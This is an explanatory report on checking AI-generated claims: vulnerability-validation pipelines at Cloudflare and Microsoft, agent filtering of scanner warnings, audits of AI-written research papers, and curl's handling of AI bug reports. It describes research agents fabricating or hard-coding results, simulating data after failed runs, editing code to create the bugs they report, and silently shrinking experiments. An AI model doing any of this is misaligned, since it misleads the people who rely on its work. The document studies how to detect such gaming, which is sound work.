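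1. Before it can file anything, the agent that found the flaw has to say who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses. This removes claims such as "a user with write access to the database can write to the database".
2. The agent supplies a proposed patch and a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original code. Cloudflare insists on the original because agents sometimes edited the source to make an exploit work and then reported the bug they had created.
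3. Ordinary code checks that the files named in the finding exist and that the test and the patch are well formed.
4. A separate agent tries to disprove the finding. It can't file findings of its own.
5. Agents running on a different model merge duplicates and judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live service. They search the company's documentation, tickets and configuration for this.
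6. Another agent applies the patch and reruns the test, which should change from failing to passing. A person reviews the patch before it goes any further.

The models here supplement execution. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working test as fake, but a working test isn't enough. One of its examples of a worthless test shows that a function for running commands runs commands. That test works every time, and only a reviewer who understands the threat can see that it proves nothing.

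By June 2026, the agents had produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057, or 58%, had passed validation. Findings from another pipeline brought the total to 13,841. Agents then removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that concerned the wrong repository or posed little risk, which left 7,245 for the engineers.

These figures measure how much the pipeline removes, but not how much of the remainder is true. The validators now reject 11% of candidates, down from 40%. Cloudflare attributes the drop to better background information for the agents that search for flaws, but validators that had become too lenient would have caused the same drop.

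An agent that tries to disprove findings can also remove most of the false ones and still leave a queue that is mostly false. PentesterLab summarises an account by bug bounty hunters Joseph Thacker and JD of a bot they spent five months building. About 80% of its raw findings were false. After they added an agent whose only job was to disprove findings, about 60% of the remaining findings were false.

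That is a bigger improvement than it sounds. Suppose the bot produces 1,000 findings, of which 200 are true. If the disproving agent passes all 200 and they make up 40% of what it passes, it also passes 300 false findings, so it has removed 500 of the 800 false ones. If it loses some true findings, it has to remove even more false ones to reach 40%. But anyone who receives the results still has to throw out three in every five.

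Bug bounty programmes closed only 14 of the bot's 126 reported vulnerabilities as not applicable or informative. Something else, presumably the two hunters, must have removed most of the false findings before submission. The blogger felixbillieres had a similar problem with an early bug bounty pipeline, where the validation step routinely confirmed plausible but wrong findings. These are accounts of individual systems, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that telling a model to be sceptical doesn't give it the knowledge it needs to recognise a convincing mistake.

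### Debate in Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, published in May 2026, describes a system codenamed MDASH, which has more than 100 specialised agents and works in five stages. The system first indexes the code and studies past changes to see where an attacker might get in. Scanning agents then look for particular kinds of flaw and record each suspicion with its evidence. In the validation stage, other agents argue for and against the finding. The system then merges duplicates. Finally, if the flaw is of a kind that an input can trigger, a proving agent tries to build that input.

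Taesoo Kim, who leads the Microsoft laboratory behind the system, explains in the company's *From research to reality* why the system has agents debate findings. When researchers report a crash, the developer often replies that the behaviour is intended and documented. Kim's team therefore gave one agent the role of a defensive developer and another the role of an exploit writer, who argues that the flaw is worth fixing because of what an attacker could do with it. If the agents can't agree, the system marks the finding as less certain, and later stages put more effort into checking it.

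The developer's role raises the question of whether the product is meant to behave that way. A canary couldn't settle that question for home storage devices.

A flaw in the Windows service that sets up encrypted network connections illustrates the kind of evidence the agents argue over. The service copied a record containing the address of a block of memory, so both copies pointed to the same block, and the service released it twice. Two network packets were enough to trigger the double release, which can let an attacker take control of a program. The code involved is spread across six files. According to Microsoft, the strongest evidence was that another part of the same code makes a similar copy and follows it with the step that is missing here. A model can recognise that comparison and another model can challenge it, but it would be hard to write a general program that did either.

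Microsoft tested MDASH on an unpublished device driver that it uses in job interviews. MDASH found all 21 planted flaws with no false positives, but this was a single run on a program with unusually many flaws. The test also covered the whole pipeline, including the proofs, so it doesn't show how much the debate contributed. MDASH scored 91.0% on CyberGym, where the security company TrendAI lists it fourth in August 2026. That benchmark measures whether a system can trigger flaws already known to be real, which leaves little to debate.

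Microsoft uses distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, to debate large numbers of findings cheaply. These models may also imitate the larger models' mistakes, and so agree with them when they are wrong. To guard against this, MDASH includes a second leading model as an independent check.

Even Microsoft prefers a proof where it can get one. For the Windows component that manages log files, its engineers wrote a plug-in that uses detailed knowledge of the file format to build a log that triggers a suspected flaw. Without a proof, Microsoft writes, a candidate is in practice "an entry on a triage backlog". The debate seems most useful for deciding which findings are worth trying to prove. Kim also names two kinds of flaw that agents still find difficult: side channels, where a program leaks secrets through its timing or other physical effects, and departures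 from a formal specification.

### How well agents filter false warnings

The most detailed measurements are of agents that check warnings from conventional code scanners. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three agent frameworks, each with three models. Their main test used 2,740 small Java programs from a public benchmark, 1,415 with a planted flaw and 1,325 without. At least one of four scanners raised a warning on 1,303 (98.3%) of the programs without a flaw. The agents had to decide whether each warning was real. They could read the code and configuration files but couldn't search the web.

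The best combination, the framework SWE-agent with the model Claude Sonnet 4, accepted false warnings on only 6.3% of the sound programs. The same model, answering from a single prompt, accepted them on 23.0%. In one program, text from a user would reach a database query unless (7 × 18) + 106 was greater than 200. The model on its own treated both outcomes as possible and reported SQL injection. The agent calculated the total, 232, and concluded that the user's text could never reach the query.

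The cost was that the agent dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it judged, or 22%. The losses varied enormously between types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the "secure" setting | 50% |
| Weak cryptography | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The agent was very good at judging cross-site scripting and injection, which a checker can often confirm anyway, but poor at judging weak cryptography, where a reviewer's opinion is most needed. This weakens the case for model reviewers. Xiong and Zhang think the agent may dismiss cryptography warnings as advice on good practice, or assume protections that aren't there. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as a vulnerability, but a gate that applied the agent's definition would still discard these findings.

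Agents also accepted false warnings because they had noticed a different problem. In several programs, a warning about weak cryptography was wrong, but the code also showed users the details of its internal errors, and the agents took this as confirmation. With the model DeepSeek Chat, SWE-agent changed 145 correct verdicts to wrong ones, all by accepting false warnings, and its explanations brought up unrelated problems such as missing cookie settings and unhandled errors. Cloudflare's rule that a validator can't file its own findings should help, since it gives the agent less reason to look for other flaws.

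A smaller test used 50 warnings from five C and C++ projects. The projects had fixed the flaws after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. SWE-agent recognised 21 of the 22 false warnings and dismissed only one of the 28 real flaws. The model recognised only eight false warnings when given a single prompt, even when the researchers included exactly the files that the agent had opened, so the benefit came from investigating step by step and not just from seeing more code.

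The results were less reassuring on 50 warnings from real Java projects. GPT-5 in the framework OpenHands recognised 93.3% of the false warnings, the highest share of any combination of model and framework, but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. A team that judged reviewers only by how many false warnings they removed would have chosen this combination.

All these models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. About half of the benchmark's programs contain a real flaw, and precision would be lower if real flaws were rarer. If only 50 in 1,000 warnings were real, the best agent on the benchmark would accept about 39 real warnings and 60 false ones, a precision of 39%.

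### When reviewers share errors

Adding a second reviewer is the obvious remedy, but as with any repeated test, its value depends on how far the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. Suppose that agents produce 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are true, and that a reviewer passes every true claim and 10% of the false ones. It passes 50 true claims and 95 false ones, so its precision is 34%. Everything it passes then goes to a second reviewer, who also passes every true claim:

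| Second reviewer | False claims left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 10% of false claims, independently of the first | about 10 | 84% |
| Passes 20% of false claims, independently of the first | 19 | 72% |
| Passes 10% of false claims overall, but half of those the first passed | about 48 | 51% |
| Passes exactly the same false claims as the first | 95 | 34% |

If c is the share of the first reviewer's false passes that the second also passes, then

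precision = 50 / (50 + 95c)

The second reviewer's overall error rate doesn't appear in the formula. A reviewer that passes 20% of false claims, with errors independent of the first reviewer's, is a better second reviewer than one that passes only 10% but repeats half of the first reviewer's mistakes. For the same reason, a slightly weaker model from another developer may be more useful than a second copy of the best one.

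Xiong and Zhang's data allow a rough estimate of c. They found 59 false warnings that both SWE-agent and OpenHands accepted. Assuming these come from the runs with Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent accepted 83 false warnings and OpenHands about 197. If their errors had been independent, they would have had only about 12 in common. Instead, OpenHands accepted 71% of the false warnings that SWE-agent accepted. With c at 0.71, precision in the example would be about 43%, not much better than with one reviewer.

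Both agents used the same model, so a different model should give a lower figure. But reviewers can make the same errors without sharing a model. Three of the conventional scanners, built by different organisations, all falsely flagged the same 710 sound programs, more than half of the total. Some code looks dangerous to almost any reviewer that doesn't follow it closely.

The example also assumes that reviewers never reject a true claim. If two reviewers each independently dismiss 22% of real flaws, requiring both to approve a finding loses about 40% of the real flaws. MDASH avoids some of this loss by marking disputed findings as uncertain instead of rejecting them, but this leaves more work for later.

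### Expert review at the end

Human experts bring knowledge from outside the models, and they can run the evidence themselves. GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried this in a pilot with MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot began with thousands of raw findings and ended with 99 private reports to six projects.

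商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that a Microsoft security model did the first scan and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the findings by hand, confirmed that the flaws were real and worked out fixes before contacting the maintainers. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

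By 15 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released 14 of the fixes. Maintainers have little reason to fix a flaw that isn't there, so the fixes suggest a precision of at least 56%. The true figure may be much higher, since the other 44 reports could be real flaws that are not yet fixed. The drop from thousands of findings to 99 is weaker evidence about precision, because the discarded findings included duplicates as well as false claims, and may have included some real flaws.

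The researchers spent an average of about two days on each project. That comes to roughly one hour per report if one researcher did the work, or seven hours if all seven did. At those rates, one expert would need between three and 25 years to review Cloudflare's 7,245 findings. Labelling scanner warnings took Xiong and Zhang less time, but one of them still needed about 20 hours for 48 warnings, or 25 minutes each. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 15 cents per warning on the benchmark. Expert review is therefore practical only after a cheaper filter has removed most of the candidates, and the expert never sees the real flaws that the filter has thrown out.

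The experts' work does save maintainers time. An ImageMagick maintainer told the pilot's organisers that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could start, and that reports with a tested recommendation had made the process much faster.

Experts don't always agree with each other either. Two experienced programmers who labelled the 50 C and C++ warnings for Xiong and Zhang gave the same answer on 43, or 86%, before they discussed the rest. *Agents vs. agents*, from the software company Elastic, describes an agent that sorts the company's bug bounty reports and matches human decisions 85% of the time. The two percentages are similar but come from different tasks, and agreement can be a misleading measure. If 85% of the reports were invalid, an agent that rejected every report would match the human decisions just as often.

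## The view that research claims need an audit of the method as well as a rerun

A working exploit establishes most of what a security report needs to. If the attack returns the secret, it hardly matters how the agent thought of it. A research claim is that someone ran a particular experiment and that it produced a particular number. A rerun tests only whether the code produces the number. If an agent typed the answer into the script, every rerun will return that answer, even if the experiment never took place.

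Chen and colleagues used their auditing tool, *FABSCORE*, to find such a case among the submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers whose main author is an AI system. The paper described a way to spot anomalies in networks that change over time and reported F1 scores 15–30% better than those of earlier methods on real datasets. The F1 score combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct. In place of a comparison with earlier methods, the code had a typed-in list of four F1 scores, the highest of them 0.85, and a comment saying that the data were synthetic and for demonstration.

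Reading the code, unlike rerunning it, can show that a program would carry out the right experiment, but not that the program works or that the paper's numbers came from it. Shen, Wu and colleagues therefore argue in *Beyond the Text* (2026) that an auditor has to both read the code and rerun it.

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that a successful run does not guarantee when an agent repeats a published experiment. The code must contain the method that the original paper describes. The data, training and comparisons must resemble the original ones. The experiment must be able to test the claim, and the results must support the conclusion. A script can finish without an error and print plausible numbers even when none of these conditions is met.

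### How FABSCORE audits a paper

*FABSCORE* gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, which works in four stages:

1. Result extraction. The agent lists the numbers in the tables and the results section, along with the figures, and treats each as a separate claim. It leaves out settings such as the number of training rounds, because the experimenters chose those and did not measure them.
2. Static analysis. The agent reads the paper, the code and any stored logs without running anything. If it finds a clear contradiction, or enough evidence to confirm a claim, it gives a verdict at once.
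3. Code execution. For the claims that remain open, the agent runs the smallest experiment that could settle the matter. If a file is missing, it first has to try to regenerate the file with the project's own code.
4. Verdict generation. Every claim receives one of six verdicts.

The 144 AI-written papers in the audit contained 6,978 claims:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a fresh run support the claim | 50.0% |
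| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The procedure matches, but the reported number does not | 3.0% |
| No code files | The project has no code for the claim | 28.8%, together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | Some code or output exists, but not enough for a decision | |

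The three kinds of fabrication add up to 1,479 claims, or 21.2%. A claim can have several faults at once, so *FABSCORE* classifies it by the fault that comes earliest in an experiment: data, then procedure, then results. In the anomaly paper, typing in the scores was a fault of procedure, but *FABSCORE* classified it as data fabrication because the paper claimed to use real data.

Under its instructions, the agent can report fabrication only when the paper visibly conflicts with something in the project, so missing code does not count. The instructions also set a strict standard for confirming claims. To confirm a figure, for example, the agent has to find the data behind the image or generate them again, rather than rely on the finished image.

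The tool does not check whether a fabrication was intentional. About a quarter of the experiment fabrications came from formulas or metrics that the code calculated incorrectly, which could be honest mistakes. Simulated or typed-in values accounted for 45%, or about 520 claims. This group includes the submission with the made-up success rate of 85.5%. About two-thirds of the data fabrications used invented data in place of the real data that the paper described.

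### Results from five sources

The overall rate of 21.2% hides enormous differences. The papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, where people could help the AI authors:

| Source | Papers | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
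| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

At Agents4Science, 16 of the 27 accepted papers contained at least one fabrication. Of all claims, 11.7% were found to be fabricated in the accepted papers, compared with 53.6% in the rejected ones. But *FABSCORE* left more than two-thirds of the accepted papers' claims undecided. Among the claims it could decide, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones. The gap is still large, but the accepted papers' overall rate is low partly because nobody could check the evidence for many of their claims.

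The share of papers with a fabrication also depends on how many claims each paper makes. The accepted papers made about 90 claims each and the MLR-Agent papers about 18, so an accepted paper had about five times as many chances to contain a fabrication.

Chen and colleagues suspect that agents take shortcuts when an idea is too complicated for them to implement. The results fit this explanation. The AI Scientist, which starts from working code and fixed datasets, did far better than MLR-Agent, which has to write everything itself. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rate of FARS, a newer system, to better models and a more elaborate division of work between agents. These systems differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

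### What the AI reviewers missed

Agents4Science also had AI reviewers, and their reviews are public. *FABSCORE* found 1,027 fabrications in 38 of the submissions. Chen and colleagues used a language model to check whether the reviews of those papers had criticised the same claims. The reviews had criticised 142 of them, or 13.8%.

The reviewers caught about half of the data fabrications and a third of the result fabrications, but only 10% of the experiment fabrications, which were by far the most common. This is probably because they worked mainly from the text. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 31 did so because the paper contradicted itself, and only two because the text did not match the code. A reviewer who relies on the text has no reason to question a typed-in score that looks plausible and agrees with the rest of the paper.

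The 13.8% figure somewhat understates the reviewers' performance, because a review received credit only for the specific claims it criticised. If a reviewer rejected a paper because one row of a table was implausible, every other fabricated row counted as missed. A conference that only needs to decide whether to trust a paper may not need its reviewers to find every fabrication. But 16 papers with fabrications got through, so finding some was not enough.

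### How much a rerun alone would catch

Chen and colleagues also had a language model sort the fabrications by cause. Only 10.2% of the 206 result fabrications, or about 21 claims, came from a conflict between the paper and a fresh run. That is 1.4% of all 1,479 fabrications, but the low share does not necessarily mean that reruns are nearly useless.

The audit's design doesn't support that conclusion, because static analysis came first and removed the obvious cases. Once the agent had found a contradiction by reading, it had no reason to run the code. About 177 of the result fabrications conflicted with logs or other files already in the project. One FARS paper, for example, reported a difference of about 10 percentage points when its own results file recorded 2.2. A rerun might well have returned 2.2 again and exposed the error too.

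Two other rules lower the count further. During the execution stage, the agent can use stored output instead of rerunning the experiment if the output clearly belongs to the claim. If a run gives the wrong number because the code departs from the paper's method, the priority rule classifies the error as an experiment fabrication, which the analysis of causes treats separately.

Measuring what reruns catch would require rerunning every claim without reading the code first, then comparing the results with a full audit. The causes of the fabrications hint at which errors would survive a rerun. If a paper reports what its code prints, a rerun will reproduce a score typed into the code or a wrongly calculated metric. Those two causes account for about 800 of the 1,479 fabrications, though nobody has checked how many of them would have passed a rerun.

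### Precision with two coding agents

The audit depends on a language model, so its verdicts need checking too. Six researchers with experience in AI examined the fabrications that *FABSCORE* reported in 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each reported fabrication separately and then agreed on a verdict. They did this for two versions of the tool, one using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the other using OpenAI's, Codex.

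| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications reported | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |

In most of Codex's false alarms, it reported an experiment fabrication where the researchers thought the evidence was too thin to decide. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full set of papers because a false accusation of fabrication is serious. The researchers saw the tool's explanation next to each claim, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

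Nobody measured how many fabrications the tool misses, because that would have meant checking every claim in every paper by hand. But the table shows that on the same 30 papers, Codex found 270 fabrications that the researchers confirmed, while Claude Code found 142, so Claude Code found at most 53% of the total. This limit is approximate because the two agents may have split the papers into claims differently. Claude Code still seems to have missed many fabrications despite its excellent precision, and the overall rate of 21.2% is more likely too low than too high.

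### ReAgent's claim contracts

Shen and colleagues, who built the system ReAgent, come closer to showing what a rerun misses, because they recorded the results of reading and running separately.

ReAgent first turns each claim in a paper into a "claim contract", a structured record of the method, data, settings, metric and reported result, and of where the claim appears in the paper. It then surveys the project, starting with the instructions and configuration files, and links each part of the contract to the code that should implement it. This static check looks for missing methods, results typed into the code, settings that differ from the contract, modules that exist but never run, and leaks of test data into training. For claims that need an experiment, ReAgent writes down what to run, what to expect and what evidence to collect.

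In the dynamic check, one agent plans and reviews while another runs the code. The second agent may make small repairs, such as correcting a file path or the environment configuration, but it must not change the experimental method or the algorithm. Otherwise, an agent trying to help could replace a broken component with its own, get the expected number, and so confirm a result that the original code never produced.

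The four possible outcomes are matched, mismatched, blocked and not reproduced. The blocked category keeps a missing file from being mistaken for a false claim. In one project, the paper reported an image quality score of 32.24 and ReAgent got 30.66. ReAgent then found that a file that should have held the trained model was a web page. It could run only the last part of the process, so the verdict was blocked.

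Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on projects from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on the best published results. AutoSOTA's developers had released their work, but Shen's team could not audit 92 of the 188 projects, nearly half. In 79 of these the data or the trained model was unavailable, in ten the source code was missing, and in three there was no report. Most projects supply less than an audit needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that few publish seeds or execution traces.

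The researchers then audited the other 96 by hand, using three Claude models to suggest possible problems. In 28, the code did not match the paper. Ten projects had methods that differed substantially from the description, but only one had typed-in results. One project's paper credited a better estimate of a treatment's effects to a new input, the estimated chance that each person would receive the treatment. The code used a different technique but ran without trouble, so a rerun would not have raised suspicion.

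Reruns reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but eight of these (24%) did not match the method in the paper. ReAgent's static check caught seven of the eight. The 24% figure is the most direct estimate so far of how often projects that pass a rerun have this problem, though it comes from one research system and a small number of projects.

It also raised false alarms. The counts below follow from the accuracy and recall that the paper reports for the static check, for ReAgent and for two alternatives using the same model, GPT-5.4:

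| Method | Projects flagged | Correctly flagged | Inconsistent projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier auditing method, adapted for the test | 94 of 96 | 28 | 0 |
| Codex, without ReAgent's contracts | 66 of 96 | 19 | 9 |
| ReAgent | 39 of 96 | 23 | 5 |

The earlier method found every problem, but only because it flagged almost everything. ReAgent was far more selective, but 16 of its 39 warnings were still wrong.

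These figures allow a rough estimate of what the static check adds to a gate. A gate that used only a rerun would pass 33 projects, 25 of them sound, for a precision of 76%. Adding the static check removes seven of the eight unsound projects. If false alarms are as common among these 25 sound projects as among sound projects in general, it also removes about six of them. The gate would then pass about 20 projects with one error, a precision of 95%, and someone would have to review the six or so sound projects it rejected.

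One auditor in the test also took a shortcut. A report claimed a small improvement, from 99.31 to 99.42, on a measure of how well a model separates two classes. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42. Codex ran a simplified version to save computing time and concluded that nobody could verify the improvement.

### Experiments that shrink without notice

Agents whose whole task is to reproduce a published paper can also take shortcuts. If an experiment is too large for the computer, an agent can use less data, train for a shorter time or lower the image resolution, and then report the result as though nothing had changed. Yu and colleagues call these unreported changes "methodological hallucinations" and built a system, ABE-Ralph, to prevent and detect them.

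ABE-Ralph also begins with a contract that sets the terms before the agent writes any code. For example, the contract for a paper on searching text names the datasets, the older search method the new one must beat, and the time allowed. It also gives the expected scores. The correct passage should be among the first 20 results for about 78% of questions, and anything from 73% to 80% is acceptable.

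The contract determines which repairs are allowed. Suppose the computer runs out of memory while processing images of 256 by 256 pixels. ABE-Ralph allows processing fewer images at a time, which solves the problem and keeps the experiment essentially the same. It does not allow shrinking the images to 64 by 64, because that would change the experiment, even though it would also solve the problem.

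After the run, the system checks the work on three levels. It compares the numbers with those in the paper, has a language model judge whether the report supports the paper's claims, and searches the code for the components that the method requires. In 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine learning papers, 13 passed every check. The other 17 had one or more of five faults:

| Fault | Runs | Example |
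|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Silent change to the protocol | 6 | The agent trained a summarising model from scratch on 50,000 examples instead of starting from the pretrained version |
| Loss of the core method or comparison | 5 | The agent never ran the older methods that the new one was supposed to beat |
| Conclusion reversed by the small scale | 4 | An image model that depends on large amounts of training data lost to older models |
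| Results under unexpected names | 2 | The output file said "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

One report claimed success on continuous control, in which a program learns to make smooth movements. All nine continuous-control experiments had crashed, and the claim was based on a much simpler task in which the program only chooses between separate actions. A reader who reran the simple task would have got the reported result.

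The reversed conclusions can occur even when the code is correct and the numbers are real. Some methods outperform older ones only with a lot of data or training. An agent that tests such a method on a small scale can wrongly conclude that a true claim is false, and rerunning the experiment will support the same wrong conclusion. The naming errors interfere only with the checking program and do no harm to the science.

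Yu and colleagues also switched off each level of checking in turn. The average score for the quality of the work was 44.2 with every level on. It fell by 0.7 points without the comparison of numbers, by 1.6 without the search for components, and by 5.5 without the language model's review. They conclude that checking numbers is a poor safeguard by itself.

That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, since the paper has mismatches of the kind it warns about. The main text says the first level tests whether the new numbers are close to the original ones and point in the same direction. The procedure in the appendix tests only whether the results file has entries for the right datasets and method, and the final decision ignores the outcome. Removing a check that did so little could hardly have made much difference. The paper also gives two different accounts of what went wrong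 in one of its 30 runs.

### From invented results to inaccurate descriptions

Invented results were common in early tests of research agents. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten machine learning research tasks. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The logs of one task show that the experiment failed to run and the agent generated simulated results instead. Agents did this even when instructed not to fabricate anything.

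Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, noticed some of the fabrications because the numbers made no sense. One paper reported 0.65 for a method that chose at random and should have scored about 0.5. A language model with access to the code and logs found more of the fabrications. This and the poor record of the reviewers at Agents4Science suggest that access to the code matters more than whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

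Ten tasks is a small sample, and the model is from early 2025. The newest evidence comes from *Into the Unknown* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). They gave nine agents 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Each problem followed up on an existing paper, and a scientist who had worked on that paper set the conditions for success. A grading agent running GPT-6 Astra then compared each paper the agents wrote with its code and logs.

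Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed on every paper. The standard was much stricter than in 2025, when the results looked as bad. The grader applied about 18 integrity criteria to each paper, and a paper failed if it missed any one of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed the grader's decisions criterion by criterion and found that the kind of failure had changed. Papers failed only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values but 52% of the checks on whether the description matched the code. The agents had done real work but described it inaccurately. A typical paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had used nine. The rate of these failures also varied widely, from zero for GPT-6 Astra to between 56% and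 84% for the six weakest agents.

This change makes the audit more important relative to the rerun. If a script trains for 320 rounds but the paper reports 400, a rerun will train for 320 again and return the published number. Only comparing the script with the text reveals the mismatch. This also takes much less time than the research, since grading all 135 papers took 63 hours and the agents needed 1,943 hours to do the work.

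Some agents now audit each other before they publish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a supervising agent had instructions to double-check its assistants' work. The researchers found five cases in which an assistant had invented or misrepresented a result. The supervisor had caught all five, and none reached the final papers. This is encouraging, but two papers are too few to establish a success rate.

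How many papers pass an audit still depends on the auditor, so a pass rate means little unless the auditor is named. GPT-6 Astra had graded its own papers along with the others, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them. Claude passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both graders ranked OpenAI's agents first, so favouritism doesn't seem to explain the ranking.

An ordinary program can do part of the work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their program for tracing numbers with a language model given the same evidence. Of 53 numbers that human annotators could not trace to the right source, the program wrongly accepted seven and the model 19. But the model recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, while the program recognised only about half. When both accepted a number that the researchers had not used to adjust the program, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. The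 researchers recommend letting the program certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for a person to review.

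## The view that the person who receives a report decides what it is worth

A claim can pass a rerun, an audit and an expert review and still be of little use to the person who receives it. Maintainers make this complaint about vulnerability reports. The program may misbehave exactly as the agent describes, and anybody may be able to reproduce the behaviour, but an attacker may gain nothing from it. Somebody who knows the software and its users has to judge whether an attacker would, which takes time even when the answer is no.

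*The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the work that a report to curl involves: checking the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the flaw entered the code, writing a public advisory, and discussing all of this with the reporter and the rest of the security team. A working proof of concept speeds up the first task but helps little with the others. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and handling them took up almost all of Stenberg's working days.

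Companies have the same problem. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop* quotes Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer. He thinks a bias towards speculative findings is reasonable in a tool for exploring code but ruinous in a triage queue, where people have to dismiss each one. GitHub wants reporters to verify their findings and send a working proof of concept. It also complains about reports that rely on unrealistic attacks, which a proof of concept doesn't rule out.

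### The difference between a bug and a vulnerability

A bug is any behaviour that the developers did not intend, and it is a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it. A program can often detect the misbehaviour, but deciding whether it is a vulnerability requires knowing who the attacker is and what the software is supposed to guarantee.

Elastic, whose products store and search data, asks of each report who would realistically carry out the attack, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack needs a setting that is not the default. Several Elastic products are designed to send web requests to addresses that users enter, so an agent could use one to fetch a canary from an internal server and prove only that the feature works. The behavior is a vulnerability if the request gets past a list of permitted addresses, or if someone without administrator rights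 can trigger it when they shouldn't be able to.

curl's difficulty comes from its enormous number of options. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes reports in which an AI model has put together a sequence of options that does something unexpected. Often no real application would use that sequence, or the problem would occur every time, so that any developer who tried it would notice at once. A script can demonstrate the behaviour perfectly well, but fixing it protects nobody.

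The label matters because it creates work. curl publishes a CVE number and an advisory for every confirmed vulnerability, and companies' security scanners then flag the affected versions. The blog archive *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) describes a large US power infrastructure company that found a flagged copy of curl's library on its Windows machines and asked the project to upgrade it. The project couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker could replace it properly. A CVE for a harmless bug creates the same sort of work for no benefit.

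Experts can also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) describes confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then retracting it as "just a bug".

### How curl's reports changed

The invented HTTP/3 crash of May 2025 was reported during a period when many of the reports curl received were worthless. In one week that December, curl received twelve submissions through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, and confirmed none of them. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, felt that he had spent the week on nothing but security reports.

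curl had paid for valid reports since April 2019. It stopped on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also moved its reports to GitHub but returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying. One reason, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, was that GitHub gave curl no way to publish invalid reports and mark them as invalid. The project wants every report to become public once it has dealt with it, including the wrong ones.

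The number of reports had fallen substantially by then, though Stenberg wasn't sure whether the end of the bounty or the move was the cause. But by late April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and they were much better. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% turned out to be vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before AI reports became common. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. The end of curl's bounty can't explain the change at those other projects, so better models are the more likely cause.

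Most of the better reports still did not describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven reports in one week, of which curl confirmed one. The others included ordinary bugs and unclear documentation.

In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. Stenberg thinks this may have been the project's best decision in a long while, because it gave them time to rest and to work on other parts of curl. When the pause ended, they knew of no harm from it but couldn't rule any out. In October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, a few weeks earlier than planned because one of them was the first it had rated high since 2023. The project would have missed that vulnerability if it had ignored the flood of reports.

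By the autumn, practically all the invented reports had gone. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) describes hundreds of recent reports, all written with some help from AI. They are typically accurate and often include good proofs of concept, but they are far too long. AI models are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity, although Stenberg adds that human reporters are too.

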